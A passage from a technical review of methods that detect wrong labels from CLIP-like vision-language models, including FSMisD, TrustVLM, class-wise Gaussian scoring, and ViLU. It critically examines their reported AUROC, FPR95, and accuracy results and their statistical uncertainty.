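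### What the two new losses contribute

Zeng and colleagues tested the losses by adding them one at a time, with four images per class. The first row of the table is their CoOp result from the separate main comparison.

| Training loss | AUROC | FPR95 | E-AURC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, main comparison | 82.24% | 70.32% | 64.61 | 69.72% |
| Cross-entropy only | 82.41% | 70.25% | 63.79 | 69.71% |
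| + negative loss | 82.25% | 70.37% | 64.47 | 69.73% |
| + negative and orthogonality losses | 82.54% | 70.08% | 62.59 | 70.09% |

In their table, the negative loss makes all three detection measures slightly worse, although they write that it helps against overconfidence and improves error detection. Only the orthogonality loss brings an improvement, and AUROC still ends up just 0.13 points above plain cross-entropy. They didn't test the orthogonality loss without the negative loss, so the pseudo-errors may contribute nothing and the benefit may come from spreading the prompts apart. The two losses may also work only in combination, for example because the orthogonality loss stops the negative prompts from all becoming the same.

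The first two rows give another reason for doubt. They should describe nearly the same procedure, since CoOp trains only with cross-entropy, but their AUROCs differ by 0.17 points, more than the whole gain from the two new losses. The setups may differ in some detail, such as prompt length. If they don't, the gap indicates how much results vary between runs.

Zhou and colleagues and Miyai and colleagues both averaged their results over three runs, but the published tables don't show how much the runs varied. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports spreads of at most 0.1 points in ImageNet accuracy over three random seeds, for prompt learning with a larger CLIP encoder. This suggests that the accuracy gap of 0.57 points at 16 images per class isn't just due to chance, but the evidence doesn't cover AUROC or FPR95.

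The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. On ImageNet, the standard error of a single AUROC at this level is about 0.2 points, similar to FSMisD's lead, though comparing two methods on the same images cancels part of that error. For FPR95 the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the choice of test images could easily explain the 0.24-point gain at four images per class, but the 1.79-point gain at 16 is hard to explain by that alone. FSMisD's FPR95 also gets slightly worse from two images per class (69.84%) to four (70.08%), which looks like noise.

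### Why random crops?

Zeng and colleagues tried two other ways of making pseudo-errors, again with four images per class. Cutout, which blanks out part of an image, gave an AUROC of 82.18%, and adding random noise gave 81.90%. Both are worse than using no pseudo-errors (82.41%), while random crops reached 82.54%. In their view, crops work better because a crop only moves the object, whereas the other two methods add something unnatural to the image.

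Zeng and colleagues also tried LoCoOp's idea of pushing local embeddings away from the class prompts. This gave 82.22% when it replaced the crops and 82.40% when combined with them. The combination had the best FPR95 of the three versions, at 69.74%, but they kept the simpler version with crops alone.

In the paper's illustrated examples, FSMisD gives lower confidence than CoOp when the background is complicated or the picture shows several objects, and higher confidence when one object is clearly in the middle. That is sensible behaviour for a detector, but it also fits a known fault of ImageNet, which counts a label as wrong if it names a second object in the picture, even when that object belongs to another ImageNet class. Part of FSMisD's gain could come from these images. The annotations by Volkov and colleagues would allow a direct check, by measuring the gain again on images with only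 one object from the ImageNet classes.

### ImageNet-100 and CIFAR

On ImageNet-100, FSMisD has an FPR95 of 54.74% and an accuracy of 89.88%, against 58.15% and 89.58% for CoOp. The FPR95 improvement is larger than on the full ImageNet, but the test set is much smaller. If it has 50 images per class, as the full validation set does, FSMisD makes only about 500 errors. The standard error of its FPR95 is then about 2.2 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

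LoCoOp's accuracy here is 84.92%, almost three points below the zero-shot model. Its setting for $K$ may be part of the reason. The original value of 200 can't work with 100 classes, because the true class is always among the top 200, so no region would count as background and LoCoOp would be the same as CoOp. Zeng and colleagues must have used a smaller value, and a poor choice would make the model treat parts of the object as background.

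They also compared FSMisD with older detectors that train a network from scratch. These include CRL and FMFP from the first section.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained from scratch | 92.77% | 32.65% | 86.98% | 61.60% |
| CRL | 93.46% | 38.92% | 87.79% | 60.88% |
| FMFP | 94.81% | 31.65% | 88.32% | 61.03% |
| FSMisD | 93.06% | 29.06% | 87.02% | 59.61% |

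FSMisD has the lowest FPR95 of these four methods on both datasets, but FMFP ranks predictions better overall. FSMisD's AUROC is about the same as plain MSP's. The paper's table omits accuracy, but it can be calculated from the difference between AURC and E-AURC. FSMisD, FMFP and the MSP baseline all classify about 95% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 77% to 78% on CIFAR-100, so accuracy explains little of the difference in their scores.

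The result is more impressive for how few labels it needs. Zeng and colleagues describe FSMisD as using four images per class where the older methods use 500, the number in CIFAR-100's training set. Four images per class are too few to train a useful network from scratch. CIFAR's tiny images are also a poor fit for CLIP, which expects much larger ones. But CLIP had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so the comparison reflects differences in training data more than differences between the detectors.

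FSMisD trains for 30 epochs (passes through the training images), compared with 200 for the older methods. Because its training set is also smaller, it processes about 0.1% as many images. The saving in time is much smaller, because each training step sends gradients through CLIP's large text encoder. Zeng and colleagues write that FSMisD cuts tuning time "to around 87%", which could mean a saving of 13% or, if they meant "by", of 87%. FSMisD also needs more graphics memory than the older methods. The developer needs this time and memory only during training. After that, the prompts' embeddings are fixed, so labelling an image takes no more computation than with ordinary CLIP.

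### What prompt learning does to confidence

FSMisD's losses are meant to reduce overconfidence, but later work suggests that models aren't always overconfident after prompt learning. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt tuning makes CLIP underconfident on the classes in the training set and overconfident on new ones. The gap between the top class and the others shrinks on the training classes and grows on new ones.

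Underconfidence alone needn't hurt error detection, because a badly calibrated score can still rank predictions well. But a threshold can work badly when calibration differs between old and new classes. Suppose a developer tunes the prompts on ten classes, uses those classes to set a threshold of 0.70, and then adds an eleventh class by name. Wrong labels for images of the new class may get inflated probabilities and pass the threshold, even though the developer tested it properly on the first ten.

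The paper again addresses this with two extra losses. One widens the gaps on the trained classes, and the other keeps the overall statistics of the embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. *M-PFT* (2026) also aims for calibrated prompt tuning, using a margin on the angles between embeddings.

Even before tuning, one medical model can be overconfident and another underconfident. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested two models on chest X-rays for COVID with a hand-written prompt. BioMedCLIP had an average confidence of 95% and was right 84% of the time. MedCLIP had an average confidence of 50% and was right 79% of the time. A loss that only lowers confidence would bring BioMedCLIP's confidence closer to its accuracy but move MedCLIP's further away. One of the study's added losses makes the text embeddings of the classes more distinct from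 each other, which the researchers expect to reduce overconfidence. FSMisD's orthogonality loss, the part that seemed to help in the ablation, is based on a similar idea.

All of these methods aim to improve the calibration of probabilities, so whether they help find errors has to be tested separately. *CAPT* (2026) instead tunes prompts on the confusions the model actually makes, to correct wrong labels rather than flag them. Confusions such as husky and American Eskimo dog resemble the errors a detector has to catch more than an image crop of snow does, so they might also make better pseudo-errors for a method like FSMisD.

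## Comparing the image with a few labelled examples

Prompt learning still scores an image by how well it matches texts. A developer can also compare a new image directly with labelled images of the class CLIP predicted. Two detectors from 2025 do this without training a network. TrustVLM, by Dong and colleagues, stores one visual prototype per class, which is the average embedding of that class's labelled images. Lin and colleagues' method represents each class with a probability distribution.

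### Why a wrong label might look wrong

The argument for these detectors is that image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of CLIP's embedding space, and that some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing images with images than with texts. If both are true, a wrongly labelled photograph should look different from real images of the predicted class.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They scaled CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 images and the matching captions to length 1, averaged each set, and found the two averages 0.82 apart. They argue that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, that two encoders start with different cones, and that training at a low temperature keeps the cones apart. When they trained a model that began with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75. *Two Effects, One Trigger*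 (2024) also found that a gap emerges when training starts with almost none, and it found that only a few embedding dimensions account for the gap.

The gap alone doesn't make MSP unreliable. If it adds the same vector to every text embedding, it shifts all of an image's cosines by about the same amount, which hardly changes MSP. Lin and colleagues worry that the gap may dominate the distances between images and texts, which is a fair objection to using the maximum cosine.

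The modality gap is weak evidence that a detector needs to compare images, because experiments on the gap have had mixed results. Liang and colleagues changed its size by shifting CLIP's embeddings. The best shift widened the gap on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy from 90.13% to 90.81%, and narrowed it on EuroSAT, raising accuracy from 54.10% to 56.45%. Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, consider the gap harmful to zero-shot classification. Fahim and Murphy (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, report better zero-shot accuracy after adding terms to the training loss that close the gap, but those terms also spread the embeddings more evenly, which could itself explain the improvement. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews experiments showing that narrowing the gap in an already trained model can lower performance. *On the modality gap and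 the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes from the literature that the gap is an inherent feature of contrastive models.

The claim about easier separation matters more. Dong and colleagues illustrate it with dogs and seaplanes, which differ by 0.13 in image-to-text similarity and 0.29 in image-to-image similarity. These margins aren't directly comparable, because the two kinds of similarity may vary by different amounts within a class. A broader test drew one image of the same class and one of another class for each test image. Image-to-image similarity gave the larger margin in about 97% of cases on Flowers102 but only 42% on Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models. The same problem of scale affects these percentages, but they partly predict TrustVLM's improvement in AUROC over MSP, with a correlation of 0.64 across ten datasets.

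Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, argue that the texts used to train CLIP also fix the images' positions relative to each other. They are responding to some researchers' doubts that CLIP's similarities between images mean much, since its training only compared images with texts. In a 512-dimensional space, an image's similarities to 512 texts determine its embedding if the text embeddings are linearly independent. Herzog and Wang also classified images from visual prototypes alone. With 16 images per class, CLIP's accuracy averaged 73.5% over 11 datasets, so its image embeddings clearly contain information about the classes.

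Look-alikes are the main difficulty for the conclusion. CLIP rarely confuses classes as different as dogs and seaplanes, but lemons and tennis balls are both round and yellow. Dong and colleagues give them as an example of a pair that can be hard to separate by image but easier by text. If CLIP labels a lemon "tennis ball" because of its shape and colour, the image will probably also resemble the stored tennis balls, so the comparison will support the wrong label. The risk seems greatest when the same image encoder is used for both the label and the check, because one misleading embedding can affect both.

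### How TrustVLM scores a prediction

Once CLIP has labelled a new image $x$, TrustVLM measures the cosine similarity between the image's embedding $E_x$ and the prototype $P_{\hat{y}}$ of the predicted class $\hat{y}$, and adds it to MSP:

$$\kappa(x) = \text{MSP}(x) + \cos(E_x, P_{\hat{y}})$$

The encoder that produces $E_x$ and the prototypes can be CLIP's own or a separate network. The following values are invented.

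| Image | CLIP's label | MSP | Similarity to that label's prototype | TrustVLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky at an odd angle | husky (right) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| American Eskimo dog | husky (wrong) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.43 |
| Lemon | tennis ball (wrong) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.60 |

MSP ranks both errors above the correct label. TrustVLM ranks the American Eskimo dog below the real husky, so a threshold of 1.50 would separate them, but that threshold would also accept the lemon.

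The formula doesn't compare the image with the prototypes of the other classes. If the white dog had a similarity of 0.80 to the American Eskimo dog prototype, that would be strong evidence against "husky", but the score would still be 1.43. A single cosine can also change with lighting or background, as the maximum logit can. These two problems may be why image similarity works poorly without MSP.

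### Separating the labels from the second encoder

Dong and colleagues tested TrustVLM with 16 images per class and three image encoders, averaging the results over ten datasets. DINOv2 and MoCo v2 learned from images without text or human labels. CLIP with ViT-B/16 supplied the labels, so accuracy is 63.63% in every row.

| Score | Encoder for the prototypes | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
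| MSP | none | 82.20% | 70.10% | 188.75 |
| Image similarity alone | DINOv2 | 77.15% | 62.26% | 214.14 |
| TrustVLM | CLIP | 84.71% | 63.20% | 177.34 |
| TrustVLM | MoCo v2 | 84.40% | 63.38% | 179.05 |
| TrustVLM | DINOv2 | 86.98% | 54.47% | 168.06 |

With CLIP's own encoder, the labelled images add 2.5 points of AUROC to MSP. Switching to DINOv2 adds another 2.3, so about half of TrustVLM's largest gain comes from a second network, which also has to process every new image. Not every second encoder helps, and MoCo v2 does slightly worse than CLIP's encoder. The choice of labelled images has little effect on the average AUROC, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.08 points over three random draws.

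The split between labels and encoder is approximate because changing the encoder also changes how much image similarity counts in the sum. If one encoder's cosines vary less, they influence the ranking less, even with equal weights. With DINOv2, doubling the weight of image similarity raised AUROC from 95.05% to 97.96% on Flowers102 but lowered it from 82.05% to 79.82% on Stanford Cars. A larger weight might therefore improve the result for CLIP's own encoder too. Equal weights need no tuning, but a developer could use some labelled images to choose a better value.

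TrustVLM with DINOv2 improves AUROC most on Flowers102 (from 85.91% to 95.05%), EuroSAT (from 76.39% to 85.48%) and the texture dataset DTD (from 79.81% to 88.55%). On Oxford Pets, which contains cat and dog breeds, AUROC hardly changes (from 89.94% to 90.05%). The result for pets fits the objection about look-alikes, but flower species also look alike, so how similar two classes look to people isn't enough to tell whether an encoder can separate them.

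For SigLIP, prototypes from DINOv2 raised average AUROC from 85.86% to 90.35%. But Herzog and Wang found that with 16 images per class, prototypes from SigLIP's own image encoder reached 82.5% classification accuracy, compared with 78.2% for prototypes from DINOv2. A developer using SigLIP should therefore test SigLIP's image encoder before adding another network.

With the same number of labelled images per class, TrustVLM with DINOv2 does slightly better than FSMisD on ImageNet in both AUROC (83.38% against 83.07%) and FPR95 (64.04% against 67.65%). But FSMisD raises accuracy to 72.01%, while TrustVLM leaves it at 66.68%, so FSMisD has the better AUGRC (73.3 against 92.4, where lower is better).

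Dong and colleagues also tried to estimate uncertainty without labelled images. They randomly altered either the image or the network 64 times and measured how much the probabilities changed. On Flowers102, the AUROC was 52.89% for altered images and 47.65% for altered networks, both close to guessing. They suggest that CLIP's predictions often stay stable across altered versions of an image even when they are wrong.

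The abstract overstates one improvement, a reduction in AURC of up to "51.87%". That number is the absolute difference between 355.66 and 303.79 on EuroSAT, with AURC on a scale of 1,000. The relative reduction is 14.6%.

### One image already helps

One labelled image per class is enough for TrustVLM to beat MSP in Dong and colleagues' test, and AUROC improves little beyond four. On Flowers102, MSP reached an AUROC of 85.91%. Three random choices of one image per class gave TrustVLM AUROCs between 93.53% and 94.02%. With four images, the range was 94.74% to 94.81%, and with 16 the AUROC was 95.05%. One image therefore gave about 87% of the gain over MSP achieved with 16. FPR95 was less stable with one image, varying from 33.91% to 38.39%.

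In the earlier example, a new image's similarity to the prototype of its class rose from 0.70 with one labelled image to 0.80 with four, but only to 0.83 with sixteen. The benefit levels off because once the prototype is near the centre of the class, more images can't move it much closer.

Extra images help classification from prototypes more than they help TrustVLM. In Herzog and Wang's tests, going from 4 to 16 images per class raised CLIP's accuracy from 63.8% to 73.5%. One reason is that classification has to find the best match among all prototypes, while TrustVLM checks only one and also relies on MSP.

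Herzog and Wang also reduced the influence of backgrounds and other details by keeping only the directions in which CLIP's embeddings of class names vary most. This raised accuracy from 43.4% to 50.7% with one image per class and from 73.5% to 77.5% with 16. The same projection might improve TrustVLM, but Herzog and Wang tested it only on classification and image retrieval.

Because using more than four images per class improves the prototypes only slightly, the remaining images can be used to set a threshold. With ten classes and 16 images each, a developer could build the prototypes from 40 images and keep 120 for the test. If the detector accepts 80% of those 120, the developer can still support a 5% bound on the risk with one error among the 96 accepted predictions.

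### When prototypes also choose the label

A second version of TrustVLM also uses the prototypes to choose the label. It computes one softmax from the image's similarities to the class prompts and another from its similarities to the prototypes, both at a temperature of 0.01. It adds the two probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The confidence score is that sum plus the image's similarity to the chosen class's prototype.

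Average accuracy over the ten datasets rises from 63.63% to 76.33%, but average AUROC falls from 86.98% to 84.31%. Accuracy rises most on EuroSAT. The last two rows below are calculated from the published rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct labels.

| EuroSAT | CLIP chooses the label | Prototypes help to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.10% | 83.56% |
| AUROC | 85.48% | 74.87% |
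| FPR95 | 53.52% | 73.50% |
| Wrong labels accepted per 1,000 images | 310 | 121 |
| Error rate among accepted labels | 43.7% | 13.2% |

The AUROC falls because the prototypes correct the errors that were easiest to detect. If an image looks nothing like CLIP's predicted class, the original version gives the label a low score. The second version may replace that label with the right one, which removes an easy error from the test. The remaining errors tend to be images that resemble the wrong class.

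For example, suppose CLIP labels four of ten images correctly. Four of the six misclassified images look nothing like the predicted class, and their labels rank below every correct label. The other two are look-alikes, and their labels rank above half of the correct labels. The correct label ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs of correct and wrong labels, so the AUROC is 83%. If the prototypes correct the first four errors, there are eight correct labels and two errors. If the look-alikes still rank above half of the correct labels, the AUROC falls to 8/16, or 50%, although the number of errors has fallen from six to two.

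Dong and colleagues offer a related explanation. Some images the second version labels correctly are still difficult and get low confidence, which makes them harder to distinguish from the few remaining errors. This can happen alongside the loss of easy errors. The prototypes are also a less independent check once they have helped choose the label.

For an operator, the second version is much better on EuroSAT. Its AUGRC is 48, compared with 203 for the original (lower is better), although the original has the better AUROC.

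An accuracy gain doesn't always lower AUROC. On Flowers102, accuracy rises from 67.36% to 99.07% and AUROC from 95.05% to 95.96%. But very few errors remain after the gain, so the second AUROC is uncertain. The FPR95 of 13.04%, for example, would result from accepting 3 of 23 errors.

Adding probabilities works better, with an AURC of 112.00, than adding the two sets of scaled similarities before a single softmax, with an AURC of 159.62. The single softmax in effect multiplies the probabilities, so one confidently wrong classifier can rule out the right class. Dong and colleagues also trained the prototypes for ten epochs. This raised average accuracy slightly, to 76.91%, and AUROC to 85.84%, still below the original version's 86.98%.

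### A probability distribution for each class

A prototype records the centre of a class but not how its images vary around the centre. Lin and colleagues model this variation with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions. They first use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the image embeddings to the 128 directions in which they vary most. They then calculate a mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class. The matrix contains the variance in each direction and the correlations between directions.

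For a new image with reduced embedding $z$, the log-likelihood under class $c$ is

$$\ell_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \log|\Sigma_c| + 128\log(2\pi)\right].$$

A softmax over all classes converts these values into shares. If $s_{\hat{y}}$ is the share of the class that CLIP predicted, the uncertainty is

$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{MSP} + s_{\hat{y}}}{2}.$$

Suppose husky embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.20 in a direction related to pose and 0.02 in one related to coat colour. An image that differs from the average by 0.10 in the pose direction is as far from the prototype as one that differs by 0.10 in the colour direction. Under the Gaussian, however, the difference in pose lowers the log-likelihood by 0.125, while the difference in colour lowers it by 12.5. A white dog would therefore have a low likelihood under the husky Gaussian, even in a common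 husky pose.

The method also differs from TrustVLM by comparing the predicted class with all the others. If the American Eskimo dog Gaussian fits the image better, the husky's share falls even when the image is a plausible husky. Lin and colleagues attribute their improvement over TrustVLM to modelling the full distribution, but the comparison between classes could explain part of it. Applying a softmax to prototype similarities, without changing CLIP's labels, would help separate the two effects.

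The softmax probably puts the predicted class's share near 0 or 1 in many cases, since a difference of 12.5 in log-likelihood corresponds to odds of about 270,000 to 1. The Gaussians then act as a second classifier, and the score depends mainly on whether it agrees with CLIP. If this classifier is right on 95% of the images CLIP labels correctly and 95% of those it mislabels, agreement alone gives an AUROC of at least 95%. This may explain the method's AUROC of 97.64% on EuroSAT, where CLIP is right on only 42.17% of images.

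PCA helps on some datasets. Without MSP in the score, it raised AUROC from 82.46% to 87.71% on ImageNet and from 84.78% to 93.18% on Food101, but lowered it from 88.61% to 86.95% on DTD. FPR95 on DTD was 100% with and without PCA. This could happen if more than 5% of the correct labels get a share that the computer rounds to zero, because accepting 95% of the correct labels would then require a threshold of zero, which accepts every label.

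### Why ten images cannot fix a full covariance

A full covariance matrix in 128 dimensions has 128 × 129 / 2 = 8,256 separate values, but ten images supply only 1,280 numbers. Once their mean is subtracted, the ten embeddings can vary in at most nine directions, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 119. The matrix then has no inverse, which the log-likelihood formula requires. Adding a small constant to every variance makes the calculation possible, but the result in those 119 directions depends on the constant, not on the images.

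At least 129 images are necessary for an inverse, and many more for a good one. For Gaussian data, the inverse calculated from $n$ images is on average too large by a factor of

$$\frac{n-1}{n-130}.$$

This factor is 2.8 with 200 images and 1.5 with 400. The method therefore exaggerates how unusual new images are, most of all in the directions where it underestimates the variance.

A diagonal covariance keeps only the 128 variances and treats the correlations as zero. With ten images, the inverse of each variance is on average too large by a factor of about 1.3 (9/7), a smaller error than the full matrix has with 400 images. PCA removes correlations across the whole dataset but not within each class, so ignoring those within a class loses some accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' test on ImageNet, the diagonal version did better than the full one below about 400 images per class and worse above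 that.

A compromise is to estimate one full covariance that all classes share. With 1,000 classes and ten images each, 10,000 images contribute to the same matrix. Herzog and Wang used a shared covariance for classification. Compared with plain prototypes, it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 63.8% to 69.8% with four images per class and from 73.5% to 79.5% with 16. It made no difference with one image per class, because a single image gives no information about how the class varies. It is not known whether a shared covariance would also improve error detection.

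### What the ten-image result used

Lin and colleagues got their main results with the full training sets rather than a few examples. For ImageNet, that means about 1,280 labelled images per class, 80 times TrustVLM's default of 16. With that many images and ViT-B/16, the full covariance gives an AUROC of 88.01% and the diagonal covariance 86.80%.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of labelled images per class on ImageNet and report that both versions beat the competing methods with only ten. The Gaussians in that test used only those labelled images, but the PCA probably used more. They write that they fitted the PCA once on each dataset's full set of training embeddings, and they don't mention refitting it for the ten-image test, so it may have used all 1.28 million training images. The result can still count as ten-shot in labels, because PCA doesn't need any.

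This matters most for tasks with few classes. Ten images per class provide 10,000 embeddings for PCA when there are 1,000 classes, but only 100 when there are ten. PCA can find at most 99 directions from 100 embeddings, fewer than the 128 the method uses. A developer would have to find unlabelled images of the same kind or use fewer dimensions.

### Two different results for TrustVLM

Lin and colleagues also ran TrustVLM with DINOv2 prototypes, but some of their results are far below the published ones. The table gives AUROC in percent for CLIP with ViT-B/16, except for the last column.

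| Dataset | TrustVLM, published | Version that also classifies, published | TrustVLM, rerun | Gaussian method | Accuracy in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.38 | 78.82 | 83.39 | 88.01 | 65.04% |
| Flowers102 | 95.05 | 95.96 | 89.18 | 98.25 | 99.01% |
| Food101 | 88.52 | 88.49 | 89.37 | 94.02 | 86.88% |
| EuroSAT | 85.48 | 74.87 | 73.72 | 97.64 | 81.06% |
| DTD | 88.55 | 78.39 | 77.17 | 92.61 | 72.28% |

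Lin and colleagues seem to have rerun the version of TrustVLM that classifies. The original version keeps CLIP's labels, so its accuracy on EuroSAT should be CLIP's 42.17%. The rerun's accuracy was 81.06%, so it must have changed the labels. Its AUROCs on EuroSAT and DTD are also close to the published results for the version that classifies. ImageNet is less clear, because the rerun's accuracy is below CLIP's 66.73%, while its AUROC matches the original version's.

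Their comparison on EuroSAT therefore tests the methods on different sets of errors. The gap of 24 points shrinks to 12 if the Gaussian method is compared with the original version's published AUROC, though the two papers split the data differently. The largest improvement that Lin and colleagues report, 23 points for SigLIP on EuroSAT, is also over a rerun, which had 80.62% accuracy compared with SigLIP's own 41.35%. The improvement would be 8 points over the original version's published AUROC of 90.09%.

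AUROC also doesn't show a trade-off between the two methods on EuroSAT. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct labels, the Gaussian method accepts 42% of all predictions, and 4.6% of those are wrong. The TrustVLM rerun accepts 91%, and 15.3% of those are wrong. The Gaussian method suits an operator who needs few errors and can review most images, while TrustVLM suits one who needs a label for nearly every image.

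The duplicated MSP results for CLIP with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, Flowers102 and Food101 also distort the comparison. Lin and colleagues' separate results for temperature scaling are further evidence that the duplicated values belong to SigLIP. Temperature scaling changes the AUROC of MSP by less than 0.6 points in every other case, but it would have to lower AUROC by 2.9, 8.1 and 2.2 points if the duplicated values were CLIP's. The temperature-scaled values of 81.28%, 85.41% and 89.21% are therefore better estimates of CLIP's MSP results.

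With these estimates, the Gaussian method's gain over MSP on ImageNet is 6.7 points instead of 3.8, so the apparent copying error understates the gain. The error also puts TrustVLM below MSP on all three datasets. With the corrected values, TrustVLM is above MSP on all three, though by only 0.2 points on Food101.

The ten-image test on ImageNet is the fairest comparison of the two methods with few labelled images. The Gaussian method does better in this test using only CLIP's image encoder, while TrustVLM also uses DINOv2. This evidence covers one dataset and one CLIP encoder. Both methods need labelled images that resemble the new ones.

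## Training a separate predictor of errors

Most of the detectors so far compute confidence with a fixed formula, but a developer can instead train a small network to do it. The developer runs the vision-language model, without changing it, on labelled images, records which of its labels are right, and trains the network to tell right labels from wrong ones. Lafon and colleagues' ViLU does this for CLIP. It finds ImageNet errors better than any detector in the earlier sections when trained on the full training set, but a few images per class give it too few errors to learn from.

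### Learning the probability of the true class

MSP is the probability of the winning class, so it is high for a confident error. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the probability of the true class instead. For the American Eskimo dog that CLIP called a husky, the winning class had a probability of 87.6% and the true class had 11.8%. The label must be right if the true class has a probability above 1/2, and wrong if it has one below $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Between those values, the label can be either.

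ConfidNet is a five-layer network that estimates the probability the classifier assigns to an image's true class, which is unknown for new images. It takes the classifier's internal features as input and learns by minimising the squared error of its estimates on the training images. For a VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 from 67.86% to 62.96% and raised AUROC from 85.67% to 86.28%. A later paper on the method, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), found that making ConfidNet deeper didn't help.

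A closely related idea is to predict the model's loss. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019) trains a small module alongside the main model to do this, and *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024) puts a similar module on top of a model's image representations. ConfidNet's target is the true class's probability, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so the two targets contain the same information. But the same change in probability can affect their squared errors very differently. If the probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, ConfidNet's target falls by 0.009, while the loss rises by 2.3.

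When the label is right, the probability of the true class is the MSP. On those images, ConfidNet learns to reproduce a number the classifier already outputs, so it can learn to differ from MSP only from images with wrong labels.

### Rel-U and pairs of classes

Rel-U learns which pairs of classes the model tends to confuse. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, define the uncertainty of a prediction as

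$$u(x) = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j, \qquad d_{ii} = 0.$$

If every $d_{ij}$ with $i \ne j$ is 1, this equals $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which ranks images exactly as DOCTOR does. Rel-U instead calculates each weight from labelled predictions:

$$d_{ij} \propto \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda\, \overline{p_i p_j}^{\,\text{wrong}} - (1-\lambda)\, \overline{p_i p_j}^{\,\text{right}}\bigr)$$

The bars denote averages over wrong and right predictions. Suppose the product of the husky and American Eskimo dog probabilities averages 0.10 when the label is wrong and 0.02 when it is right. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the pair gets a weight of 0.04 before scaling. A pair gets zero weight if its average product is no larger for wrong labels than for right ones. An image whose probability is split between two breeds that the model often confuses therefore gets a higher uncertainty than one with the same split between two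 classes that it rarely confuses.

The formula needs no gradient training, and Dadalto and colleagues say hundreds or a few thousand labelled predictions are enough. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, Rel-U had an FPR95 of 18.3%, compared with 21.5% for DOCTOR and 32.7% for MSP. On CIFAR-100, Rel-U and DOCTOR tied at 41.5%. AUROC was similar for all methods.

Rel-U does less well with CLIP, where its average AUROC over Lafon and colleagues' 13 datasets is 80.7%, below MSP's 81.8%. It beats MSP on EuroSAT (76.3% against 64.1%) but does worse on ImageNet (75.1% against 80.8%). The number of class pairs may be part of the reason, since EuroSAT's ten classes form 45 pairs and ImageNet's 1,000 form 499,500. It can't be the whole reason, because Rel-U also does worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Lafon and colleagues used $\lambda$ = 0.15 for every dataset, while Dadalto and colleagues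 got their best results at 0.5 or above.

### How ViLU works

ViLU's network receives three vectors for each image. Two of them are CLIP's embedding of the image, $f$, and the embedding of the predicted class's prompt, $t_{\hat{y}}$. The third summarises all the candidate classes from the point of view of this image. Cross-attention, a standard building block of transformers, produces it as a weighted average:

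$$a = \sum_{c} \alpha_c\, W_V t_c, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}_c\!\left(\frac{(W_Q f)\cdot(W_K t_c)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are trainable matrices and $d$ is the length of an embedding. For a typical husky, nearly all of the weight might go to the husky prompt, so the summary would be close to that prompt's transformed embedding. For the white dog, the weights might be 0.50 for husky, 0.45 for American Eskimo dog and 0.05 for Samoyed, and the summary would lie between the first two breeds. The network can learn that such a summary often goes with a wrong label. Because the summary is an average, the number of candidate classes can vary between images.

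The three vectors, 1,536 numbers in all for CLIP with ViT-B/32, pass through four layers with 512, 256, 128 and 1 outputs. A sigmoid turns the last output into a failure score $\hat{e}$ between 0 and 1.

Lafon and colleagues show that a simple function of the three vectors gives $f \cdot t_{\hat{y}}$, the cosine with the predicted class. This is the maximum cosine, a much weaker score than MSP on ImageNet. The derivation therefore does not establish their claim that the design generalises MSP, which depends on the gaps between cosines. To recover MSP, the network has to use the third vector as well.

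The training loss is a weighted binary cross-entropy, with $e = 1$ for a wrong label and $e = 0$ for a right one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl[\,w\, e_i \log \hat{e}_i + (1-e_i)\log(1-\hat{e}_i)\bigr], \qquad w = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\right)$$

$B$ is the number of images in a training batch, and both counts come from that batch. At 90% accuracy there are nine right labels for every wrong one, so $w = \ln(1 + 9) \approx 2.3$. This only partly balances the two groups, because errors make up 10% of the images and about 20% of the total weight. A weight of 9 would give the groups equal shares. The weight equals minus the natural logarithm of the error rate, so it drops below 1 when accuracy is under about 63%. On EuroSAT, where CLIP is right 35.8% of the time, each error counts only 0.44 times as much as a correct label.

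The weight $w = 2.3$ raises the score above the true chance of error. If a label has a true chance $q$ of being wrong, the output that minimises the loss is $wq/(wq + 1 - q)$, so a 10% chance of error should give a score of about 0.20, and a 30% chance about 0.50. The order of the images stays the same, but an operator can't read the score as an error probability and still has to use labelled images to set the threshold.

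### Results with large training sets

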